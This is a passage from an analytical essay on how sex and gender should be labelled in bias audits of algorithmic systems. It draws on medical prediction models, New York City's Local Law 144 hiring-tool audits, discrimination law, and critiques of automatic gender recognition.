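Medical Xpress' *Gender bias revealed in AI tools screening for liver disease* (2022) gives headline figures of 44% of cases missed among women and 23% among men. Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden this gap, because on the original data three of the four models were slightly more accurate for women, for whom they raised fewer false alarms. Balancing the data narrowed the gap for the random forest and widened it for logistic regression.

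The dataset included only 92 women with liver disease, and the 100 runs reshuffled the same records, so the results are weak evidence about women elsewhere. Straw and Wu call their analysis "sex-stratified", but the column they used was headed "gender". This hardly weakens the finding, because a 21-point gap among 92 women is about 19 missed cases, far more than mismatched labels could plausibly explain.

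Later studies have found similar gaps. Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, reviewed 60 papers on heart-disease models and found only three that drew attention to sex differences in performance. When they rebuilt a heart-failure model from 299 patients' records, it missed a significantly larger share of cases in women than in men in 13 of 16 experiments, by 3 to 18 percentage points. None of the remedies they tried removed the gap.

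Separate models for each sex have not solved the problem either. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, Jamalinia, Targher and colleagues (2026) measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when a model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one. Their best model for men scored 0.793 and their best for women 0.681, but the test set had 134 people and the margins of error overlap. The researchers suspect that routine clinical measurements are less informative about women. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023), the score of a liver-cancer model trained on men dropped from 0.927 to 0.834 when the model was applied to women, and training on both sexes together worked best.

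### Agreement with the informatics critique

Sullivan and the medical informatics researchers both reject a data field that mixes sex with gender identity. The UK census office nearly created one. Sullivan (2021) recounts in *Social scientists need data on gender identity and on sex* that the office proposed telling people in England and Wales they could answer the sex question according to their gender identity, although the census had a separate question on identity. After a judicial review, it told them to give their legal sex.

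Sullivan objects on technical grounds that a merged variable is useless for finding out which factor matters. Most people answer it with their sex, so it is almost a copy of the sex variable, and a statistical model that includes both cannot separate their effects. Much like Albert and Delano, the review also recommends documenting how every database defines and collects sex. It recommends storing a patient's preferred name and title separately, so that nobody has to change their recorded sex to be treated respectfully.

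Sullivan would always ask for sex, call it "sex", and add a question on gender identity only where the organisation intends to use the answers and the group is large enough. Kronk and colleagues would have hospitals ask both questions and call the first "sex assigned at birth". An auditor who has answers to both can run Sullivan's comparison unchanged, so the disagreement matters most when a form has room for only one question.

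### Objections and replies

Many existing fields do not record birth sex, so an audit that uses them is not an audit by sex in Sullivan's sense. Sullivan agrees, and reports that some patients with a changed NHS "gender" marker have missed screening they needed. The review recommends that the markers no longer be changed, which could help future audits, but an auditor using today's records can only report what the field contains.

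Hormone treatment can change the traits that a medical model measures. A trans woman who takes oestrogen may have some test results closer to other women's than to men's. Sullivan replies that clinicians can ask for further details where a medical purpose requires them, and a default does allow this. Still, the male/female split is coarse even for cisgender patients. Jamalinia and colleagues note that women's metabolic advantages over men disappear after menopause. Sau, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues (2025), who built a heart-risk model from electrocardiograms, object that a two-way sex variable misses differences in risk within each sex.

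Intersex people fit the two categories poorly. Sullivan answers that they have a sex like everyone else, though doctors may need to investigate to determine it, and that a few hard cases do not make a category useless. *A big ask* draws a comparison with deaths, which statisticians count even though the boundary between life and death is occasionally unclear. The review adopts Sax's low estimate of how many people are intersex and concludes that general surveys should not ask, since the question would be intrusive and yield too few answers to analyze. This is a fair defence of the two categories for most audits, but it does not show that a laboratory tool works for people with unusual hormone levels. A specialist medical study would have to test that.

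Sociologists for Trans Justice's *Statement on Sex and Gender within Survey Methodology* (2020) argues that advantage and disadvantage depend largely on "how others perceive our gender". If a recruiter takes a trans woman for a cisgender woman and rejects her for being a woman, an audit by birth sex counts her rejection among the men's. Sullivan answers that sex affects transgender people too, and that only separate variables for sex and gender identity can show how much each matters. Sullivan's review does allow interviewers and police officers to record sex from a person's appearance, provided they note that they did so. A label recorded this way describes how someone else perceived the person, which is what these sociologists think matters.

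## The case for using the category the law names

Sullivan and the informatics researchers both look for the label that describes people most accurately. Someone who sees a bias audit as a tool for enforcing discrimination law does not need to find that label. On this view, the auditor should sort people into the classes the law protects, under the headings employers already use in their reports to the government, and leave the definition of sex to others.

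New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit's groups come from the EEO-1, a form on which US companies with at least 100 employees report the sex and race of their workforce each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

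### Comparability and cost

The form dates from 1966. According to the EEOC (2026), employers used the first version to report the number of employees of each sex in nine kinds of job, and the numbers in four minority groups. The agency has since revised the race categories, for example by adding one for people of two or more races, but the form still divides employees into male and female. An auditor who uses those headings can compare an employer's figures this year with its earlier audits, or with another employer's. Former Democratic commissioners of the EEOC and civil rights groups defend the form for a similar reason. They say that without it the agency would lose an important way to track how women and racial minorities have fared since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

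Shared headings also let auditors pool data. New York's rule allows an auditor to combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which helps when one employer has too few applicants for a meaningful test. Pooling would be much harder if each employer had its own list of sexes and genders.

Using the law's categories saves large employers some money because they already have software with these codes in it. They still have to ask applicants for the information, since the EEO-1 covers employees and the audit covers applicants, but they can use the same questions. Even simple reporting is expensive at scale. The EEOC (2026) estimates that the EEO-1 and five related reports cost employers almost $275 million a year.

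Asking more questions would also mean collecting more sensitive data. *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a collection of responses to the city's draft rule, includes a letter from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. The group warned that LGBTQ people may not feel comfortable sharing such information, and asked the city to consider this if it ever extended the audits beyond race and gender.

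### The rule, step by step

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* gives the procedure for a tool that selects candidates:

1. The auditor takes the categories from the EEO-1, which has two sexes and seven groups by race or ethnicity.
2. The auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio of each category.
3. The auditor does this separately for the sexes, for the racial and ethnic groups, and for the fourteen combinations of the two, such as Asian women.
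4. The auditor leaves out anyone whose sex or race is unknown, but states how many such people there were.
5. The auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then justify the omission and still give the category's number of applicants and its selection rate.

Some tools score candidates without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and compares the share of each category that scored above it. In one of DCWP's examples, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women scored above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

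The labels must come from data that employers collected. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), rules out inferred demographic data, so an auditor in New York could not guess applicants' sex from their names. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data and explain where it came from.

DCWP's main example, which it made up to illustrate the rule, has these figures for sex:

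| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Female | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.979 |

The women's ratio is 0.470 / 0.480, or 0.979 before rounding. The tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race, who are not in the table.

A reader would normally judge 0.979 against the four-fifths benchmark of 0.8, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that federal agencies adopted in 1978. DCWP describes its own calculations as consistent with those guidelines, but the city sets no pass mark. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool scored 0.5 would only have to publish the figure. DCWP tells employers to consult other discrimination laws to decide whether they must act.

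### Twenty-six applicants

Suppose that 26 of the 2,571 applicants in the table are transgender and that the tool selected six of them. These numbers are invented. The selection rate for transgender applicants is 23.1%, about 0.48 times the 48.0% rate for men. That ratio is far below four-fifths, and the difference in rates is statistically significant by the test the EEOC uses.

The published table would be the same, because it already counts each of the 26 as male or female. If each row included 13 of them and the tool selected three of those 13, the women's ratio would be 0.979. If the tool had instead selected transgender applicants about as often as everyone else, the ratio would be 0.980.

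The summary can leave out the 26 transgender applicants because the EEO-1 has no category for them, not because of the 2% exclusion. DCWP's example includes a row for a smaller group, the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women who applied. The tool selected seven of them, and the table reports a ratio of 0.789. An auditor could have used the exclusion to omit that ratio, but would still have had to publish the number of applicants and their selection rate, from which anyone could calculate it.

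Non-binary applicants have no row either. An auditor would probably count them as "unknown", along with people who skipped the question, even though the non-binary applicants answered it.

The EEO-1 never had a non-binary category. According to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Submits Request to Eliminate Optional Disclosure of Non-Binary Data*, employers could previously mention non-binary staff in the form's comment box. In April 2025 the EEOC asked to end that option, citing President Trump's executive order on the definition of sex. The law firm Proskauer reports that the White House budget office approved the change. Cooley's *EEOC Opens 2024 EEO-1 Data Collection* (2025) quotes the new instruction, under which the form "provides only binary options (i.e., male or female)". The change probably didn't affect New York's audits, because the city's rule uses only the categories employers must report.

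The city does not seem to have changed its categories since then. In July 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* still listed the rule that took effect in July 2023. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Using the form's categories also does not settle what they mean. DCWP's definitions do not include "sex". An auditor will presumably count a transgender woman who ticks "female" as female and one who ticks "male" as male. The new federal instruction fixes the number of boxes but does not explain who belongs in each. An auditor who pools ten employers' data therefore has the same problem that Albert and Delano found in hospital records, even though the headings match.

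### How well the city enforced the law

If the labels are meant to help enforce the law, their value depends partly on whether anyone enforces it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that judged DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public service line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

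DCWP had also reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

These findings weaken the enforcement argument for New York so far, but they give some support to fixed categories. The Comptroller's staff could check DCWP's work because the rule specifies what every summary must contain. If each auditor had chosen its own groups, an outsider would have found it harder to tell an incomplete summary from an unusual one.

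A worse problem is that many audits may be missing, and better labels would not help an applicant whose employer never commissioned an audit. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reprinted the Comptroller's announcement, reports that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Employers also have some room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, told DCWP during the consultation that employers would describe their tools as one factor among many to avoid the audit.

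### The law beyond the form

So far, "the category the law names" has meant the category on a reporting form, but discrimination law protects more people than the form counts.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination because of sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the US Supreme Court held that an employer who dismisses someone for being gay or transgender violates that ban. One of the workers in the case, Aimee Stephens, lost her job at a Michigan funeral home after telling her employer that she would start living as a woman. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female. It reasoned that the employer would have tolerated the same behaviour from a worker registered female at birth, so Stephens's sex was part of the reason it dismissed her.

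The Court also considered an employer who fires a woman for not being feminine enough and a man for not being masculine enough. The group totals may balance, but the employer has discriminated twice. This is a serious problem for a two-row audit, because a tool designed to reject transgender applicants of both sexes could leave the impact ratio for women close to 1 even though every such rejection was unlawful.

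However, Bostock does not make New York's table legally defective. The case concerned the deliberate treatment of individuals, while an impact ratio measures a tool's effect on groups, regardless of intent. The Court did not decide whether an employer violates Title VII if its tool happens to select transgender applicants less often.

New York's own laws are clearer. The state has listed gender identity or expression as a protected characteristic since 2019. The city's Human Rights Law treats gender identity as part of gender, and it allows claims over practices that disproportionately harm any protected group, even unintentionally. An employer in the invented example could therefore publish a ratio of 0.979 under one city law and face a claim under another over the ratio of 0.48 for transgender applicants. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which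 enforces the broader Human Rights Law.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The act also protects gender identity, so an Illinois employer checking its compliance would have good reason to compare transgender applicants with others.

British law defines sex more narrowly than New York law does, but a British audit might need more categories. In For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. Under the act's provisions on sex, a trans woman is therefore a man, even if she has a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for many other purposes. An auditor who followed the ruling would sort people much as Sullivan recommends.

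But the same act protects "gender reassignment" as a separate characteristic. It covers anyone who is proposing to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of changing physiological or other attributes of sex, and it does not require medical treatment. The Court stressed that trans people keep this protection, and added that a trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats her badly because they take her to be a woman. To match these protected characteristics, an audit would need one comparison by biological sex and another by gender reassignment. "Gender reassignment" is not quite the same as "transgender", because someone's gender identity can differ from their birth sex without their proposing to change anything.

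Following the law limits an audit to two categories only if "the law" means the reporting form. New York City's Human Rights Law and the Equality Act each give the auditor reason to make at least one further comparison. The comparability argument also does not hold across countries. Two applicants with identical histories, one in New York and one in London, could be recorded under different sexes, so a vendor that sells the same tool in both cities could not safely combine the tables.

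Defenders of the New York rule can fairly reply that it only sets a minimum. DCWP says so explicitly and lets auditors add explanations of the data or calculations. Every employer then produces the same basic table at a modest cost, and those with better data can add to it. But few are likely to do so, because an employer has little reason to publish a ratio of 0.48 that a rejected applicant could use in court.

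### If the form disappears

Relying on another agency's form also carries the risk that the agency will abolish it. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed to end the EEO-1 and the five related reports. New York's rule defines its categories by citing the form and the federal regulation that requires it, and the proposal would remove that regulation. The city might argue that the old categories still apply, but the rule does not explain what happens if the form ends.

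The EEOC's reasons also challenge the idea that enforcement needs routine counts. Its majority argues that collecting data from every large employer, without any allegation against them, may encourage those employers to discriminate to improve their numbers. The agency would still request records when it investigates a particular employer. That may work for a worker who knows why she lost her job, but it works less well for applicants to a company that uses automated screening. The Comptroller found that these applicants are often unaware of the screening, and people who don't know about it seldom complain.

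The four-fifths benchmark is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says employers would still be liable for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, known as disparate impact, because that liability does not depend on the Guidelines.

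New York could continue its audits by writing the two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups into its own rule. It would then have to decide whether to add a category for transgender applicants. So far it has been able to avoid that decision because its rule refers to a federal form.

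## The case for choosing the label by what the system responds to

Some researchers doubt that any single variable can work for every audit. They think an auditor should find out what the system responds to and then choose the label. A face analyser has no access to a birth certificate, and a model that reads heart traces may never receive the patient's name. Sullivan's default question, by contrast, is meant to apply generally. If New York wrote its own list of categories, it would also apply that list to every hiring tool, whether the tool scored a typed CV or a video interview.

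Nobody seems to have set out this argument in full as it applies to bias audits. *Sex Contextualism*, an essay by the historian of science Sarah Richardson (2022), provides much of the groundwork, but it is about laboratory research on mice, roundworms and cell cultures.

### Sex in the laboratory

Richardson describes how researchers at the University of Alabama found that female mice with infected wounds resisted sepsis without treatment. When they repeated the experiment, the untreated females all succumbed. The first batch were at the point in their cycle when oestrogen peaks, and the second at a point when it is low. If the researchers had compared females with males, the result could have depended on which batch they used. They then proposed oestrogen injections for wounded soldiers of both sexes.

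Richardson concludes that the groups that matter for this treatment are defined by oestrogen level. The two treatment groups include at least four kinds of patient: females at the high point of the cycle, females at the low point, females past the menopause, and males. According to sex contextualism, the general version of this idea, what counts as "sex", how many sexes a study needs, and whether sex matters to it depend on the research context.

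Richardson compares sex with age. Researchers distinguish chronological age from biological age, and a 72-year-old heart can have a biological age of 40. Which one a study should use depends on the research question, and nobody concludes from this that age is unreal. Richardson likewise accepts that sex is real and that comparing males with females is sometimes the right design, but researchers have to say what they mean by sex in a given study and justify the choice.

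The essay expressly leaves out gender identity, so an auditor who applies it to names and faces is extending it. Medical audits are closer to Richardson's subject. *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research* (Boulicault, Gompers and colleagues, 2025), which Richardson co-wrote, discusses the sleeping pill zolpidem. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended dose for women, who clear the drug more slowly. After adjustment for body weight, the difference between the sexes is no longer statistically significant. It may still exist, but a dosing system that used weight might serve both sexes better, and an auditor who compared only women with men could not discover this.

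Watkins and DiMarco (2025), in *Sex eliminativism*, go further and argue that biologists should consider replacing the concept of biological sex with more specific variables in much of their work. An auditor who agreed would group patients by hormone level or weight and would not compare male and female patients. That seems a mistake for audits, because the comparison has exposed large gaps, such as the missed liver disease in women, before anyone knew which bodily trait was responsible.

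### What a label measures

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives auditors a way to judge whether a label suits its purpose. It borrows the social sciences' distinction between a construct, the thing a researcher wants to know about, and the data that stands in for it. Some US health systems, for example, wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care and used the cost of care as a substitute for need. Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their care had cost less. In one model that used cost this way, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

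They write that construct validity is "always a matter of degree", and it depends on the use. Standing height is a good guide to where most people want a kitchen worktop, but a bad one for wheelchair users.

Jacobs and Wallach's tests also work on demographic labels. Suppose an auditor uses the F in a hospital record to stand for a high oestrogen level. One test is whether the label agrees with a better measure of the same thing, such as a blood test. The two should agree fairly well among patients of 30 and badly among patients of 70. Another test is whether the label picks up something unrelated. If F means gender identity at one clinic and birth registration at another, a gap between F and M may partly reflect a difference between the clinics. They also ask how using a measurement affects people. The same F would pass easily in an audit of software that takes the letter as input, because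 there the auditor wants to measure the letter itself.

Jacobs and Wallach do not fully support choosing labels this way. They say people should ideally report their own gender, and they call inferring it from other data "fraught" even when researchers are careful. But a face analyser responds to a photograph, and a person's own answer may not match what the photograph shows.

### Whether sex can be a separate cause

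*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) denies that an auditor can isolate sex and measure its effect, which the phrase "what the system responds to" suggests is possible. Its main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments.

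The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyzes the case with a causal diagram, in which sex affects the choice of department and both affect admission. With S for sex, D for department and A for admission, the diagram becomes two equations:

- D = f(S)
- A = g(S, D)

The direct effect of sex in the mathematics department is g(female, maths) − g(male, maths). This is how much the outcome would differ if everyone applied to mathematics and only the sex on the form changed. Pearl treats such a direct effect as the sign of discrimination.

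The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each link in the diagram can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails for sex. They ask what would be left of being Catholic without Mass, the Pope and the resurrection, which they argue are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it. Likewise, in their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so no "sex on its own" remains once an analyst has removed all such facts.

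They give the example of an admissions officer who rejects everyone with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning and do not affect how people are treated elsewhere.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say most interpretations of the classic audit study, in which researchers send out applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, make the same mistake. A counterfactual audit applies this method to software, for instance by changing "he" to "she". Their objection is weaker for these audits than for Berkeley, because an auditor can change one word in a file and leave the rest alone. If the score moves, the system responds to that word. But a screener may still disadvantage women by marking down netball and career breaks, even if changing the pronoun doesn't move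 the score.

### Separate Alzheimer's models for women and men

Some developers use sex only to improve predictions and make no claim about causes. In research on Alzheimer's disease, which is almost twice as common among females, this can mean analyzing males and females separately. *Functional variants identify sex-specific genes and pathways in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a machine learning search for genes linked to the disease. When the sexes were analyzed together, the search found genes involved in the immune response. When they were analyzed separately, it found stress-response genes in males and cell-division genes in females, and these sex-specific genes improved predictions of who was at risk.

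Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025), in *Sex in the medical machine*, studied three sex-stratified approaches to Alzheimer's, meaning ones that treat the sexes separately. They identified three processes that can occur when a model includes a two-way sex variable:

- **Effacing contested knowledge:** scientific disagreements disappear from view.
- **Obscuring social factors:** a difference with social causes appears under the heading of sex.
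- **Ossifying binary sex categories:** "male" and "female" harden into fixed natural kinds.

Social factors matter a good deal in this disease. Boulicault and colleagues list education, socioeconomic status and partner violence, along with women's longer lives, among the known contributors to the gap between women and men.

Ichikawa and colleagues conclude from their cases that people are likely to read the sex categories as self-evident causes of disease, even when the model's developers intended no causal claim. A model that predicts well can still mislead people in this way. The review *Alzheimer's 2030* recommends that AI models include biological sex and measurable social factors, such as education and the burden of caring for others, as separate features. That would make the social factors visible, though the sex variable would still have two values.

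If a system uses separate models for each sex, an auditor should compare error rates by the field that assigned each patient to a model. Calling the groups "recorded F" and "recorded M" would make readers less likely to take the result as a finding about biology.

### From routes to labels

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, objects to fairness researchers' similar habit of writing "let A be the protected attribute" and assuming that any attribute will do. One widely used test of language models began with 16 known stereotypes, including that women should not work in science and engineering. Its developers applied every stereotype to every group, which produced the claim that Asians should not work in those fields, close to the opposite of the actual stereotype of Asians.

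Wang accepts that many methods carry over from race to gender, but wants researchers to justify each transfer. It might be informative to count a multiracial person in two racial groups, for example, while counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Wang also argues that the form of discrimination under study determines which version of an attribute is relevant. This gives an auditor a procedure:

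1. List everything the system receives about a person, and the past outcomes on which its developers trained it.
2. Work out how each item could carry information about sex or gender.
3. Choose the label that best measures that information, and write down the reason.
4. Where possible, change only that item and see whether the output changes.

Sex or gender can affect a system's output by at least five routes:

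| Route | What carries it | Matching label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body | A blood test, scan or heart trace | The sex characteristic that affects the reading, such as hormone level |
| Appearance or voice | A photograph or recorded interview | Gender presentation, as observers judge it |
| Name and text | A résumé or cover letter | The gender that the name and wording suggest |
| Recorded field | An M or F on a form | Recorded sex, exactly as the system received it |
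| Past human treatment | Earlier decisions in the training data | What the people who made those decisions knew or assumed |

The recorded field is the easiest route to find because it appears on the form. Davis, Danielsen and colleagues (2026), in *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties*, found that 112 of 602 tools on MDCalc take sex or gender as an input. (Deb and colleagues counted 84 on the same website, perhaps because they defined a tool differently.) Some of the 112 add points for one answer, and others use it to interpret another input. Fewer than half came with any text justifying the variable's inclusion.

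Names are harder to use because they signal several attributes at once. Wang points out that no typical Black name is without a gender, so an auditor who swaps names has to be careful not to change race and gender together.

The effects of how people were treated in the past are the hardest to audit. If doctors often missed heart disease in patients they took to be women, a model trained on their diagnoses would learn to miss it too. An auditor who scored the model against the same diagnoses would count those misses as correct answers. The auditor therefore needs both a suitable label and a measure of the disease that does not depend on those doctors' diagnoses.

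### One woman, four systems

Nina, an invented transgender woman, has taken oestrogen for six years. Strangers see a woman, and her hospital record says F.

If a model's only input is an electrocardiogram, the F in a transgender woman's record cannot affect its output. Her hormone levels may influence some features of the signal, and others may depend on the size of her heart, which male puberty probably affected. An auditor who counts her with the women assumes that her heart resembles a cisgender woman's, while one who goes by birth registration assumes that it resembles a man's. The auditor should record both her hormone treatment and her sex assigned at birth, and report patients like her separately if there are enough of them.

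For a face analyser, the matching label is gender presentation, so Nina goes in the group of people observers see as women. This label only determines her group. If the analyser also guesses her gender and outputs "male", the auditor needs a separate standard to judge whether the guess is wrong. Her gender identity is the natural standard if the product addresses customers as "sir" or "madam".

Most of what Nina submits to a résumé screener, including her name, suggests a woman, but an old certificate in her former name might not. The auditor can test whether the certificate affects the screener's output by submitting the résumé with and without it. If the developers trained the screener on recruiters' past decisions, and some recruiters knew that certain applicants were transgender, the auditor also needs to compare transgender applicants with others.

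The last system is a risk score that takes recorded sex as input. Suppose it adds one point for F and recommends a drug at two points, and Nina already has one point for her age. She gets the recommendation only if she is recorded as F. The auditor can show this by changing the letter, and should group patients by recorded sex to see how the score affects each group. Whether Nina should take the drug is a separate question about her body.

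Together, Nina's four audits use hormone treatment, birth registration, gender presentation, the gender of her name, recorded sex and possibly transgender status. Albert and Delano's advice to document each variable matters even more here, because a reader who sees only "women" in four reports would assume the word meant the same thing in each.

### Weaknesses and a reply

What a system responds to cannot by itself show which groups deserve protection. Suppose a résumé screener marks down career breaks, and some transgender applicants have one because they took time off for surgery. An auditor who chose groups only by what the screener responds to would compare people who had breaks with people who did not, and would miss that transgender applicants were losing out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of earlobes illustrates why a trait becomes a concern for discrimination law, which is because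 of how society treats the people who have it. The auditor has to begin with the groups that matter and then use what the system responds to in deciding how to identify their members.

Auditors also may not know which signs of gender a system responds to, because a vendor may keep its model secret and a screener can pick up gender from a school, a sport or a turn of phrase. They can still repeat the audit with several labels. Comparisons of women with men will usually give similar results, because most people's labels agree. The uncertainty matters much more for people like Nina, whose labels differ.

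Letting auditors choose the label more freely also makes cheating easier. Suppose a face analyser fails on 2% of men. Among 1,000 women, observers agree on the gender presentation of 950, and the analyser fails on 19 of them, also 2%. Observers disagree about the other 50, and it fails on 20. An auditor who labels by identity finds a failure rate of 3.9% for women, nearly twice the men's, while one who labels by presentation and drops the unclear cases finds no gap. A vendor that had seen both results could publish the second and give a respectable reason for it.

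The best reply is that the auditor can choose the label before testing. Jacobs and Wallach say researchers must state and test the assumptions behind a measurement before they use it. For an audit, this would mean writing a dated plan in which the auditor names the label, explains why it fits the route, and states how unclear cases will be handled. The auditor would then publish the planned result and mark any later comparison as an addition. For the face analyser, the auditor would have to justify dropping the 50 women before anyone knew how the system performed on them.

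A plan would not stop a vendor from testing its system privately and then proposing the label that gave the best result. A regulator could make this harder by setting one label for each kind of system, such as gender presentation for face analysers. All audits of face analysers would then use the same groups, which would also restore some comparability. Comparing different kinds of system would still be difficult, so a city that let the label vary would probably want to keep a fixed table like New York's as well.

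Labelling people is just as intrusive when the type of label is chosen in advance. To audit a face analyser by gender presentation, someone has to look at each photograph and decide whether the person looks like a woman. Jacobs and Wallach expect such inferences to cause harm even when the auditor means well.

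## The case against assigning these labels

The case against labelling people in audits grew out of criticism of automatic gender recognition, software that classifies a person as a man or a woman from their face, voice or body. Its developers have proposed using it to choose advertisements and to control who enters a bathroom.

In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes examined 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition from 1995 to 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two categories, and 72.4% treated it as something a person cannot change. The second figure is lower mainly because many papers did not discuss the matter. One team wrote of a face tagged as female that "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" and did not mention that the person might be transgender. Keyes argues that when a system's mistakes fall mostly on one population, they amount to discrimination,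 however small that population is.

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology. None could think of a way gender recognition software would benefit its users. Seven said being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three said it would be the same, and three said it would be better. One reason given for preferring a person's mistake was that "people you can correct". Because the study had only 13 interviewees, who responded mostly to imagined situations, it is good evidence of what transgender people fear but not of how often those fears come true.

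An auditor has a better motive than an advertiser, but these critics argue that a label collected for fairness can still harm the person it describes. Few of them want to abolish labels entirely. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, say they are not opposing all use of demographic data. Guyan (2022), in *Queer Data*, describes a dilemma in which LGBTQ people who go uncounted may miss out on recognition and funding, but a count can also describe them wrongly or entrench inequality.

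### Harms to the people in the data

The most direct harm is that these labels can out transgender people. The answers to the two-step question identify every transgender person who answers both parts truthfully, while a column containing only "female" identifies almost none. Hamidi's interviewees feared that being outed could lead to losing a job or being attacked. Removing names reduces the risk, but Andrus and Villeneuve warn that others may still be able to re-identify people.

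Even a published table can identify a transgender applicant. If a firm reports that one transgender person applied for a post and was rejected, colleagues who know the applicants may work out who it was. New York City would need to set a minimum group size if it added a row for transgender applicants to its audit tables.

Another objection is that stored categories go out of date. Someone who ticked "woman" on a form in 2023 may identify as non-binary by 2026, and an audit that uses the old answer will misdescribe them. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend letting people update their answers when an organisation uses the data over a long period. Updates would solve most of the problem for a one-off audit, which needs only a current answer. They would not help people who reject all the available categories, because an auditor can only leave them out or put them in a group they do not accept.

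Inferring gender is worse than asking, because the auditor may repeat the very error the audit should detect. Suppose a face analyser labels six of 20 transgender women as men, and the auditor sorts the same photographs with similar software that makes the same six mistakes. The audit will then find that the analyser was right every time. Keyes found a related problem in 12 studies that used gender recognition to analyze people, mostly on social media. None of them mentioned transgender people or discussed the limits of the software's idea of gender. In one study, the researchers compared the software's guesses with words such as "wife" or "dad" in Twitter profiles, and the guesses matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. (Algorithms that infer gender from health records raise the same worry.)

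Finally, organisations can reuse the data for other purposes. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending from demographic data and criminal histories. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Hamidi and colleagues describe researchers who collected transgender people's online videos without their knowledge to build a dataset for face recognition.

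A change in the law can have a similar effect. A Texas patient who told a clinic their birth sex some years ago could not have known that the state would later require treatment algorithms to include it, and never agreed to that rule, whatever its medical merits.

People who expect misuse are less willing to share information. Andrus and Villeneuve report that the number of Grindr users who entered their HIV status dropped dramatically after users learned that the dating app had passed this information to analytics firms. The patient "Doe", who was recorded as male on every item although his notes mentioned transition, may have made a similar choice. But none of these cases involved a bias audit, and Andrus and Villeneuve do not cite one in which someone used audit data to harm the people in it. The risk is an inference from how organisations have treated similar data. The inference seems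 reasonable, since a list of transgender employees would be just as useful to a hostile reader whatever the reason for compiling it.

### Finding problems without a gender column

The simplest alternative is a complaint channel. A user reports a bad result, the operator tries to reproduce it, and the developer fixes the fault. Outsiders can also collect these reports in a public register, such as the AI Incident Database. Complaints have worked for some glaring failures. For example, Google removed the label "gorilla" from its photo software after it was applied to pictures of Black users.

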